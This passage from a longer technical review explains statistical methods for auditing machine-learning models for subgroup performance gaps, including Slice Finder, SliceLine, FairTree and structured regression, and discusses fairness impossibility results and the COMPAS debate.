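If the model treats everyone alike and an auditor flags every subgroup with a statistically significant gap (a p-value below 5%), about 156 of the 3,124 subgroups (5%) will look like failures. The subgroups overlap, so the number varies a lot from one sample to the next, but the average is still 156.

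False alarms become a problem well before there are thousands of subgroups to test. Chung and colleagues calculate that with only eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%.

### Small groups have wide margins

One group in FairVis's income demonstration had 44 members. If a model classifies 31 of 44 people correctly, its accuracy is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 82%, or about 13 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many people.

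This calculation uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small groups than the simplest textbook formula. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) uses it in a toolbox for comparing how well medical models work on different patient groups.

Suppose the model is right about 85% of people overall. The whole interval for the 44 people is below that, but chance could still explain the gap if many groups were checked. If the model's true accuracy were 85% for every group, it would get 31 or fewer right in a given group of 44 only about 1% of the time. Among 100 separate groups of this size, though, the chance that at least one looks this bad is about 65%. Hiding small groups, as FairVis's size filter does, leaves the people in them out of the audit.

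### Stricter tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 3,124 subgroups, each p-value has to be below 0.0016%. An auditor could then flag the group only if the model was right about at most 25 of the 44 people (57%).

Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses a slightly less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/3,124, the next with 5%/3,123 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%.

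Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing every pair of the 3,124 subgroups would take almost 4.9 million tests. The meval toolbox instead compares each subgroup with the people who differ from it on every defining feature. For women under 25, these are the people aged 25 or over who are not women. This leaves out young men and older women, so a gap could be due to age, sex or the combination. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results, because the p-values are then no longer valid.

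*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* sets different standards for two tasks. To flag groups with bad results, it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. It ranks the p-values of all m groups from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 10% × k/m, and flags the first k groups. In its COMPAS audit, this means on average about 90% of the flagged groups really had a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above the overall rate.

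Certifying that a model works well enough for a group needs a stronger guarantee than flagging a problem, because wrongly certifying is worse than wrongly flagging. So the paper computes limits on the gaps that hold for all the groups at once. It resamples the test data many times, records the largest scaled error across the groups each time, and uses these errors to set the margins. Unlike Bonferroni, this method accounts for the overlap between groups.

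Certification takes a lot of data, though. In one simulation, a simpler yes-or-no version certified only 14.5% of the qualifying groups when it had 100 test cases, and 71% when it had 1,600. Finding no significant gap in a small sample therefore doesn't show that the model works equally well for everyone.

### Slice Finder

Slice Finder, a program by Chung and colleagues, defines each high-loss group, or slice, with a rule such as "female and under 30". The loss here is log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. It is 0 if that probability was 100% and 0.69 if it was 50%.

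For each slice, Slice Finder compares the average loss with that of everyone else and computes an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere).

An effect size of 1 means the averages differ by one standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The program also runs Welch's t-test, which divides the same difference by its likely sampling error:

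t = (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice / size of slice + variance elsewhere / number of others).

A search for hidden subgroups needs both effect size and statistical significance, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large slice, and a large difference can arise by chance in a tiny one.

To keep descriptions short, Slice Finder starts with slices defined by one feature value and adds a second condition only to those that have not already qualified as problems. If married people qualify, it won't report married people under 30 separately. This keeps the list readable, but it can hide a subgroup within a reported slice where the model performs much worse.

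To limit false discoveries, Slice Finder uses alpha-investing. It starts with an error budget, uses some of it on each test, and regains some whenever it finds a significant slice. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder tests large slices with short descriptions first and uses much of the budget on them, on the assumption that they are the most likely to be real problems.

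These were its top five slices for a random forest trained on about 30,000 records from the Adult data:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married, with a civilian spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of exactly $3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of exactly $4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

FairVis also found low accuracy among wives in its demonstration. Slice Finder's list suggests that the problem affects married people more generally.

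Chung and colleagues also tried finding slices with a decision tree, assuming for this comparison that every slice was significant. Two of the tree's top five slices had only seven and five people, with effect sizes of 0.58 and 1.07, which shows why the significance test is needed.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced Slice Finder's separate requirements with a single score:

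score = α × (error in slice / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of cases / size of slice − 1).

The first part rewards a high error rate, the second penalises small slices, and the weight α sets the balance between them. The whole data set always scores zero, and SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores.

Take the model that is wrong about 14% of 1,000 people overall but 30% of the 200 people in group B. With α = 0.95, group B scores

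0.95 × (30/14 − 1) − 0.05 × (1,000/200 − 1) ≈ 0.89.

A group of 20 people with a 50% error rate would score just below zero, because it is so small.

SliceLine is fast because it can skip most of the search. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove people, so it can't increase the slice's size or its total error. SliceLine uses these limits to calculate the highest score any narrower slice could reach, and skips slices that could not make the final list. It is still guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices.

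On the Adult dataset, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search slices with up to three conditions, and no test took more than 68 seconds. Sagadeeva and Boehm cite a time of over 100 seconds for Slice Finder, but that was with a single worker, while SliceLine ran on a server with 56 processor cores.

SliceLine has no significance test, but it does have a minimum slice size, normally 1% of the data or 32 cases, whichever is larger. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely if the minimum is large and a person checks the results. This argument is less convincing for the Python package sliceline, whose default minimum is 10 cases. Its documentation describes this minimum as ensuring statistical significance, but a model with 85% accuracy will get four or more of ten people wrong about 5% of the time. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a search that uses both a minimum size and a p-value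 threshold.

### What bins hide

Slice Finder's main search and SliceLine both need categories, so they cut continuous features such as age into bins. Suppose a model is wrong for 40% of people under 25 and 10% of everyone else. If ages are evenly spread, a bin from 20 to 29 has an error rate of 25%, which hides the sharp change at age 25.

Wide bins mix affected and unaffected people, but narrowing them leaves fewer people in each bin and requires more tests. SliceLine also allows only one bin per feature in each slice. If a problem affects everyone aged 20 to 39, ten-year bins would split them into two smaller slices, each with a lower score than the whole group.

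### FairTree

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids bins by adapting a method psychologists use to check whether test questions are equally difficult for different groups. It works with residuals, which are the model's predictions minus the true values, so a positive residual means the prediction was too high.

To test a feature such as age, FairTree sorts the cases from youngest to oldest, subtracts the average residual from each case's residual, and keeps a running total of the results. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model overestimates young people and underestimates older ones, the total climbs and then falls.

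Here are eight people whose incomes a model has predicted, with residuals in thousands of dollars. The residuals already average zero.

| Age | 22 | 27 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 50 | 57 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Running total | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The test statistic is the furthest distance of the running total from zero, divided by the residuals' standard deviation times the square root of the number of cases:

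8 / (2.24 × √8) ≈ 1.26.

In a large sample with no real pattern, the scaled total behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. Such a path goes further than 1.358 from zero only 5% of the time, so 1.26 is not quite significant. If there were two people at each age with the same residuals, the statistic would be 16 / (2.24 × √16) ≈ 1.79, which is significant. The critical value is only a rough guide for samples this small. FairTree would then split the cases where the total peaked, between ages 38 and 44.

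One test covers every possible cut-off age, so trying them all requires no correction. FairTree tests each feature this way, applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of features, and splits on the feature with the lowest p-value. It repeats this within each resulting group until it finds no more significant changes or the groups are too small. For unordered features such as occupation, it uses half of the data to order the categories by average residual and the other half for the test.

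### Bias and variance

FairTree distinguishes bias from variance. Bias means that predictions for a group are systematically too high or too low compared with those for others, while variance means that they are more scattered. In Debelak's example of an automated essay grader, bias would lower non-native speakers' scores in general, while high variance would make scores accurate for some of these speakers and arbitrary for others.

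The running total of residuals detects bias. To detect differences in variance, FairTree squares the residuals and computes a second running total. If it has found a bias, it first subtracts each group's average residual so that the bias doesn't look like extra scatter. In the income example, the averages are 2 for the younger four and −2 for the older four. Subtracting them leaves residuals of 1 and −1 in both groups, so there is bias but no difference in variance.

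Debelak suggests that bias may require a change to how the model learns, and that variance may require more or better data on the group. The suggestion about variance is less reliable for classifiers. If 50% of a group are high earners and the model correctly gives everyone a probability of 50%, the residuals have a variance of 0.25. In a group where the right probability is 10%, the variance is 0.09. FairTree could report a difference in variance between these groups even though the model has nothing left to learn from its features.

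### How well FairTree detects problems

Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay scores, where one of five features was related to the errors. He compared it with SliceLine and with a second version of FairTree that shuffles group membership 5,000 times to see what differences chance would produce. The table shows how often each method flagged any feature, with 500 essays split into two equal groups:

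| Gap in average error | FairTree, running total | FairTree, shuffling | SliceLine, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| 0.1 points | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| 0.2 points | 94% | 9% | 34% |
| 0.3 points | 100% | 35% | 66% |
| 0.4 points | 100% | 88% | 96% |

With α = 0.6, SliceLine found nothing in any of the simulations. With α = 0.9 and only 100 essays, it raised a false alarm 94% of the time.

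This comparison is a little unfair to SliceLine. Debelak treats α as a detection threshold, but it is the weight in SliceLine's score. For a slice containing half the data, a positive score requires an error above 1.67 times the average when α = 0.6, and above 1.11 times when α = 0.9. A gap of 0.2 points raises the squared error in the affected half to about 1.07 times the average, so SliceLine should ignore it at either setting. The simulations are good evidence that SliceLine's score cannot replace a significance test, but weaker evidence that it is bad at finding large problems.

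FairTree has more difficulty with small groups. If a share p of the n cases has an average error that differs from the others' by d, and the errors have a standard deviation of s, the statistic is roughly

√n × p × (1 − p) × d / s.

Debelak tested a gap of 0.25 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a minority of 50 among 500 essays, the formula gives about 1.0, which is below the critical value, and FairTree detected a problem 31.5% of the time. For a minority of 100, the formula gives 1.8, and FairTree detected a problem 90.8% of the time.

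The running-total version also classified the problem correctly in 89% of the simulations with only bias, 83% of those with only variance and 80% of those with both. When the model was biased against pupils on one side of an age cut-off, FairTree identified age as the cause every time, while SliceLine, which had age in four bins, did so 2% of the time.

FairTree was less reliable when features were correlated. In one simulation, the model was biased against essays on a particular topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always detected bias but identified the right feature only 66% of the time.

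Testing one feature at a time can also miss groups defined by a combination of features. The earlier model that failed younger women and older men could have the same average error and scatter for both sexes and both age groups, so FairTree would not make a first split. Slice Finder and SliceLine could find these groups because they also check combinations.

### FairTree on the Adult data

Debelak then trained a random forest on the Adult dataset, reaching 85.5% accuracy, and deliberately damaged its predictions for about 9,000 test cases. He created bias by adding 0.35 to the predictions for everyone under 25, and variance by adding random noise to the predictions for people working more than 55 hours a week. He also included a shuffled copy of age as a control.

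| Feature | Problem added | Running total | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Bias | Both (p < 0.001) | Bias (p = 0.003) |
| Hours per week | Variance | Both (p < 0.001) | Variance (p = 0.001) |
| Education | None | Both (p < 0.001) | Both (p = 0.001) |
| Shuffled age | None | None (p = 0.505) | None (p = 0.768) |

Both versions found the damage and did not flag the control, but only the shuffling version labelled the problems correctly. Debelak thinks the running-total version picked up minor differences that become significant in a large sample. The running-total version took 21.6 milliseconds, and the shuffling version took 26.4 seconds. Only the education result was a natural problem with the model. The demonstration didn't test FairTree's search for intersectional groups, because Debelak ranked the features by p-value instead of splitting the data repeatedly.

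When Debelak binned hours and age, with ten-year bins for age, FairTree placed the change at age 35 instead of 25. SliceLine missed both added problems and reported men as the subgroup instead. That was not necessarily a mistake, since Chung and colleagues' model also had a higher loss for men (0.41) than for women (0.22).

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Some groups are too small for any test. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, age and sex gives 32 groups, and nearly half have fewer than 25 members.

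One solution is to combine a group's own result with information from other groups. A simple version, called empirical Bayes, moves each result towards the overall average:

estimate = average + w × (group's result − average),

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ² is the variance of true performance between groups, and σ²/n is the sampling variance for a group of n people. Suppose overall accuracy is 85% and the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. For the group of 44 with 70% accuracy, w is about 0.46 and the estimate is 78%. With 440 people, w would be 0.90 and the estimate 72%.

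Structured regression uses more information about which groups are similar. It predicts each group's performance from separate effects for race, age and sex, an extra effect for the exact combination, and other facts such as the patients' average number of hospital visits. It chooses the effects that minimise

sum of (predicted − observed performance)² / sampling variance + λ × total size of the effects.

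If λ is zero, the predictions equal the groups' own results. If λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose the value in between that best predicts data left out of the fit.

In one test, estimates from repeated samples of 5,000 records were compared with the results for the full set of 73,988 hospital admissions. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and a related method called James–Stein were all much more accurate than using each group's own results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression also gave confidence intervals that were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

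The drawback is that a small group whose results really are terrible will look closer to average than it is. When Herlihy and colleagues analysed speech-recognition errors, the method lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, the group with the highest rate. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes a related objection to Bayesian models. It accepts that their estimates may be more accurate, but favours confidence intervals as a basis for statistical and ethical judgements.

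The evidence in the speech data is also easy to overstate, because the 4,282 recordings came from only 105 speakers. Treating every recording as independent suggested that race and sex combined to produce an extra effect on errors (p < 0.001). When Herlihy and colleagues first averaged each speaker's recordings, they found evidence for separate effects of race and sex, but not for an extra effect of the combination.

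### Audits of images and of uncooperative companies

*CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) combines demographic features with photo conditions such as lighting, blur and glasses. In tests of models that guess gender from faces, it found groups whose accuracy was up to 26.43 percentage points below overall accuracy.

Aslam and colleagues rank the groups by accuracy and guard against chance only with a minimum group size. The worst group in such a ranking usually looks worse than it is, because it ranks last partly by chance. Its accuracy would therefore tend to improve on new photographs even if nobody changed the model. Aslam and colleagues check the same groups again after trying to fix the model, and a fresh set of photographs would help separate a real improvement from luck.

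In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an outside auditor who can only send cases to a company's model and see the answers. Their algorithm chooses which cases to send, and they prove limits on how many it needs to estimate the largest gap between groups in the model's average predictions, whatever the distribution of the data. One version still works if the company falsifies some answers, as long as the chance of a false one is below 50%. However, the auditor has to choose the groups in advance, and a gap in average predictions doesn't show whether the model is wrong more often about one group.

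### What each method guarantees

| Method | Groups it examines | Protection against chance |
|---|---|---|
| meval | Combinations up to a limit the user sets | Limits the chance of even one false flag |
| Slice Finder | Combinations of categories or bins, shortest first | Limits the expected number of false flags relative to all flags |
| SliceLine | All combinations of categories or bins above a minimum size | None beyond the minimum size |
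| FairTree | Splits on one feature at a time, without bins | About a 5% chance of a false first split if no feature matters |
| *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, flagging | A list chosen in advance | Limits the expected share of flags that are false |
| *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, certifying | A collection chosen in advance, which can be infinite | All limits hold at once with a chosen probability |
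| Structured regression | A list chosen in advance | Reliable intervals in tests, but no correction for picking out the worst group |

Most of these guarantees are approximate and work best in large samples. They also assume that the cases are independent, which the speech recordings were not.

An auditor using any of these searches can better guard against chance findings by splitting the test data, as Holstege and colleagues did, and using the first half to find suspicious groups and the second to test them. If the search produces ten candidates, a Bonferroni correction has to allow for only ten tests instead of 3,124. For a group with 44 members in the second half, accuracy would then only have to fall to 68%, instead of 57%, to be significantly worse than 85%. The auditor needs twice as much data to have 44 people left for the test, but can search the first half in any way.

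## Does a real gap between subgroups show that a model is unfair?

A gap between two groups' error rates can be too large to be due to chance even if the model isn't flawed. Groups differ in ways that make their members easier or harder to classify, so even the best possible model usually has different error rates for different groups. To judge whether a gap is unfair, an auditor needs to know what causes it and how the errors affect people.

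### An accurate score with unequal error rates

Suppose a lender uses a score that estimates each applicant's probability of defaulting on a loan. The score has only two values, 0.2 and 0.7, and is perfectly calibrated in both of the lender's groups. Of the people who score 0.7, 70% default, whichever group they belong to, and of those who score 0.2, 20% default. The lender flags everyone who scores 0.7, which is half of group A and a fifth of group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

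| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged, would repay | 150 | 60 |
| Not flagged, would default | 100 | 160 |
| Not flagged, would repay | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate of default | 45% | 30% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 150/550 = 27% | 60/700 = 9% |
| False negative rate | 100/450 = 22% | 160/300 = 53% |

People who would repay are three times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. Yet a given score means the same risk of default in both groups, and the lender treats everyone with the same score alike. The gap arises because more people in group A have high scores. The group therefore has more false positives and fewer people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the first number divided by the second.

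To equalise the false positive rates, the lender would have to treat people with the same score differently. For example, it could flag 164 of the people in group B who score 0.2. About 131 of them would have repaid, which would raise the group's false positive rate to 27%. But the 164 people flagged are no riskier than the 500 people in group A with the same score, none of whom the lender flags.

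### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the conflict follows from how the measures are defined. If p is a group's base rate, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate).

For group A, the false positive rate is 0.45/0.55 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.78 ≈ 27%. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the model makes no false positives.

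Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.

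All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. To see why, let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

p = (1 − p)x + py.

If x and y are the same for both groups, this equation has only one solution for p, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. In the lending example, the negatives average 0.34 in group A and 0.24 in group B, and the positives average 0.59 in group A and 0.43 in group B.

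Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as well as software. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that a conflict remains even if the first condition is weakened so that differences in the groups' average scores only have to match the differences in their base rates.

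The group with the higher base rate usually has the higher false positive rate, but not always. Suppose everyone in a third group scored 0.45 and 45% of them defaulted. The score would be calibrated, but the lender would flag nobody, so the group's false positive rate would be zero even though its base rate is higher than group B's.

### What this settled about COMPAS

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it gave Black people a higher-risk score about twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed this in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the company was describing predictive values, whereas the reporters had compared true and false positive rates.

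Both sides' figures were right. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants, with similar precision for both groups at cut-offs of 4 and above. Its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision made some gap in error rates unavoidable. To give Black defendants the same precision and false positive rate as white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%.

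The mathematics did not settle which measure courts should care about, and it did not show that base rates were the only source of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and seriousness of the charge. The remaining difference could come from other information that COMPAS uses, so it is a reason to investigate further but not proof of bias.

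### Four ways in which groups can differ

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond base rates. They assume that the goal is to predict accurately for every group, and consider the best possible model, which gives each person the true probability of a positive outcome given the model's inputs. If even this model has a gap between subgroups, the gap alone is not evidence that someone built the model badly.

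The answer depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model has information about which group a person is in. In this table, "equal calibration" means that positive outcomes are equally common in every group at any given score. "Equal error rates" means that every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

| Case | What differs between groups | Guaranteed if the model uses features only | Guaranteed if it also uses group |
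|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each feature value is | Equal calibration | Equal calibration |
| Outcome shift | The chance of the outcome for people with the same features | Neither | Equal calibration |
| Label shift | The base rate, while people with the same outcome have similar features | Equal error rates | Equal calibration |
| Presentation shift | The features of people with the same outcome, while the base rate is the same | Neither | Equal calibration |

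Covariate and outcome shift apply when the features lead to the outcome, as smoking leads to heart disease. One group may smoke more (covariate shift), or an unrecorded cause such as pollution may put one group at higher risk (outcome shift). Label and presentation shift apply when the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. The disease may be more common in one group (label shift) or cause different symptoms in that group (presentation shift).

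Label shift shows most clearly why a developer may have to choose between equal error rates and correct probabilities in each group. Suppose a disease affects 50% of one group and 10% of another, equally large group. In both groups, 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom. A model that uses only the symptom predicts a 77% chance of illness for everyone who has it. If doctors flag anyone with a predicted chance above 50%, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups. But the true chance of illness for people with the symptom is 89% in the first group and 47% in the second. A model that also uses the group predicts these correct probabilities, so doctors flag nobody in the second group, and recall and the false positive rate there both drop to zero.

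In all four cases, even the best possible model may be more accurate for one subgroup than another, and it may also differ between subgroups on other average measures of performance. Forcing these measures to match can therefore make predictions worse for someone.

### Weighted evaluation

If groups perform differently only because one is older, the gap should disappear when an auditor compares people of the same ages. Pfohl and colleagues make such comparisons by weighting the test cases. They choose a control variable V, which can be the features, the true label or the model's score. To examine group B, they give each person in the whole population a weight proportional to the probability that somebody with the same V belongs to group B. This gives V the same distribution in the weighted population as in group B. They then calculate

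T = performance in group B − performance in the weighted population.

In the lending example, let V be the score. Group B contains 200 of the 700 people who score 0.7, so each of the 700 gets a weight of 2/7. It also contains 800 of the 1,300 people who score 0.2, so each of those gets a weight of 8/13. The whole population has 210 false positives and 1,040 true negatives. After weighting, these become 210 × 2/7 = 60 and 1,040 × 8/13 = 640. The weighted false positive rate is 60/(60 + 640), or about 9%, the same as in group B. T is zero, so the difference in score distributions explains the whole gap.

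Suppose that only 50% of the people in group B who score 0.7 would default, instead of 70%. The false positive rate would be 13.5% in group B and 10% in the weighted population. The remaining 3.5 points come from a real fault, since a score of 0.7 overstates the risk for group B.

What the comparison tests depends on V, the variable it controls for. Controlling for the score tests for equal calibration. Controlling for the features tests whether a features-only model performs equally well on people from different groups who have the same features. For the best possible model, the features explain the gap under covariate shift. The true label explains it under label shift, but only if the model does not use group membership.

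A gap that another feature explains can still be the developer's fault. Suppose a model does little better than guessing for people over 60 because the training data included few of them, and group B is older than group A. Controlling for age would remove the gap between the groups, although more data on older people might have prevented the errors. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend using weighted evaluation alongside ordinary disaggregated evaluation.

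### Testing the theory on simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues first simulated each case with 70,000 people, training boosted trees on 50,000 and testing them on the other 20,000. The results largely matched the theory. Adding group membership to the model's inputs generally improved its predictions, except under covariate shift or when the features already almost revealed the group. For models trained without group membership, controlling for the features removed the gap in average log loss only in those two situations.

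They then used census survey records from California, divided by race and ethnicity. One model predicted which of 950,197 people had incomes above $50,000, and another predicted which of 729,432 lower-income people had public health insurance. Base rates varied widely between groups. About 50% of White people and 20% of Hispanic people in the first dataset had incomes above $50,000, while 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people in the second had public insurance.

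The two tasks gave different results even though they used data from the same survey. Features such as education and occupation explained more of the gaps in the income task, where adding race and ethnicity helped only a little. For insurance, the features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Calibration errors were small in both tasks, but the same score from the features-only insurance model meant different things for nearly all the groups.

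In the income task, Pfohl and colleagues found unequal calibration for a combined group called "Other", which had only 8,910 people. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not solve this, but training a separate model for each group helped. They suggest that adding the feature may have failed because the group was so small.

### What the observed data cannot show

The comparisons so far assume that the test data represent the people the model will be used on. But a bank usually learns whether somebody repays only if it approves the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that an auditor can still compare approval rates, because they do not depend on the missing outcomes. Comparing error rates requires either ignoring rejected applicants or predicting whether they would have repaid, and those predictions may be biased.

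Selection is most harmful when it depends on both the outcome and the group. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the negative cases in both groups, but only 50% of the positive cases in one group and 25% in the other. If each group started with 1,000 people whose true chance of a positive outcome was 50%, the data would contain 400 negatives from each group, but 250 positives from the first and 125 from the second. The chance would then appear to be 38% in the first group and 24% in the second.

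A model that gave these two probabilities would be perfectly calibrated on the observed data and pass a weighted evaluation that controlled for its score. But in the full population, its predictions would be 12 points too low for the first group and 26 points too low for the second. No test that uses only the observed data can detect this error, because the data would look the same if the true chances were 38% and 24% and nobody was missing. To detect it, an auditor needs outside knowledge of how people got into the data.

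Some kinds of selection do less damage. If selection depends only on features that the model uses, the best possible model is still correct for everyone. If selection depends only on the outcome, the best model that uses group membership gives wrong probabilities, but a given score is off by the same amount in every group. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) recommends that auditors state which population they want to draw conclusions about, which should at least be the population the model will be used on.

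The labels can also be wrong for people who are in the data. Chouldechova notes that the COMPAS data record new arrests, not new crimes. She adds that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics available at the time. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and three quarters in the other, the recorded base rates will be 20% and 30%. Policing would then have caused the difference in base rates that seems to explain a gap.

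### When unequal error rates matter anyway

Even when a gap has a statistical explanation, people still bear its consequences. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives one sentence to everyone labelled high-risk and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is

(long sentence − short sentence) × difference in false positive rates.

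If defendants rated high-risk get sentences 12 months longer than those rated low-risk, the 21-point gap in COMPAS's false positive rates would give Black defendants who do not reoffend sentences an average of 2.6 months longer than those of white defendants who do not reoffend, whatever the cause of the gap.

A false positive can also be a benefit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, COMPAS is used to decide who receives helpful services instead of who stays in prison, so more false positives among Black people would not seem unfair to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also bases the choice of fairness measure on the decision being made. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a risk score that a doctor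 interprets.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates, even for detention. In one of Long's examples, a teacher grades two sections of a class by the same standard, and 80% of the B grades are correct in each. In one section, two of the 20 students who deserve an A get a B, a false positive rate of 10%. In the other, four of the 10 who deserve an A get a B, a rate of 40%. Long thinks a wronged student in the second section should complain about the mistake itself, and has no reason to complain that the teacher was unfair to that section.

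For Long, fairness depends on weighing the harm of mistakes properly. In a simple version, the decision-maker should flag someone if their probability is above

harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + harm of a false negative).

If wrongly detaining somebody is four times as bad as wrongly releasing somebody, the threshold is 80%. Long accepts that detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities. That greater harm could justify a higher threshold for them, whatever the base rates are.

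Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives error rates a larger role, arguing that calibration concerns what to believe about a score, while fairness is usually about how to act on it. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, that is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the model is compounding an earlier injustice, but it is not proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In the lending example, the ratio is 150 to 100 in group A and 60 to 160 in group B, although the score is equally accurate for both groups at each value.

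Long's argument against equalising false positive rates for their own sake is convincing. But it depends on the probabilities being right, and biased arrest records would make them wrong in a way calibration tests could not reveal. Accurate data can also reflect injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods may have few ways to show a lender that they differ from their neighbours. It also cites Lazar and Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

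### What to check before calling a gap unfair

Someone who finds a gap on a dashboard such as FairVis can investigate it in this order:

1. Find out what happens to people whom the model gets wrong, and choose the error rate that measures the more serious harm.
2. Compare the groups' base rates and precision, both of which FairVis shows. If the base rates differ but precision is similar, unequal error rates are to be expected.
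3. Check whether the same score means the same thing in each group. This requires the model's probabilities, which FairVis's measures do not use. If a score overstates risk for one group and leads to a penalty, the case for calling the model unfair is strong.
4. Repeat the comparison with weights, controlling for features that could explain the gap. Then try adding features, collecting more data on the group or training a separate model for it. An avoidable gap is harder to defend, even if the weights explain it.
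5. Ask who is missing from the data and who recorded the labels. If a group's outcomes are more likely to be missing or wrong, neither a gap nor the absence of one is reliable evidence.

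## Do people reach sound conclusions with these dashboards?

A dashboard can show a real fault and still fail if its user overlooks the fault or explains it away. Developers have built many interactive tools for inspecting models, but researchers have rarely checked whether users reach correct conclusions with them.

### Google's What-If Tool

*The What-If Tool* describes a free program from Google that combines PD plots, subgroup comparisons and adjustable thresholds. Users need a trained model and a set of cases, but do little or no programming. The program can handle about 100,000 rows of tabular data on an ordinary laptop.

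A user can pick one case, edit its features and run the model again. In a demonstration on the Adult data, a neural network gave one person a 34% chance of a high income. When the user raised the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, the predicted chance rose to 99%.

The tool can also find the most similar case with the opposite prediction. For this person, that was someone slightly younger who worked longer hours and had no capital gains. This seems to contradict the first result, where higher gains raised the prediction. But the PD plot shows that the network associates small capital gains with low income, and not zero gains or large ones, which someone who tried only one edit could easily have missed.

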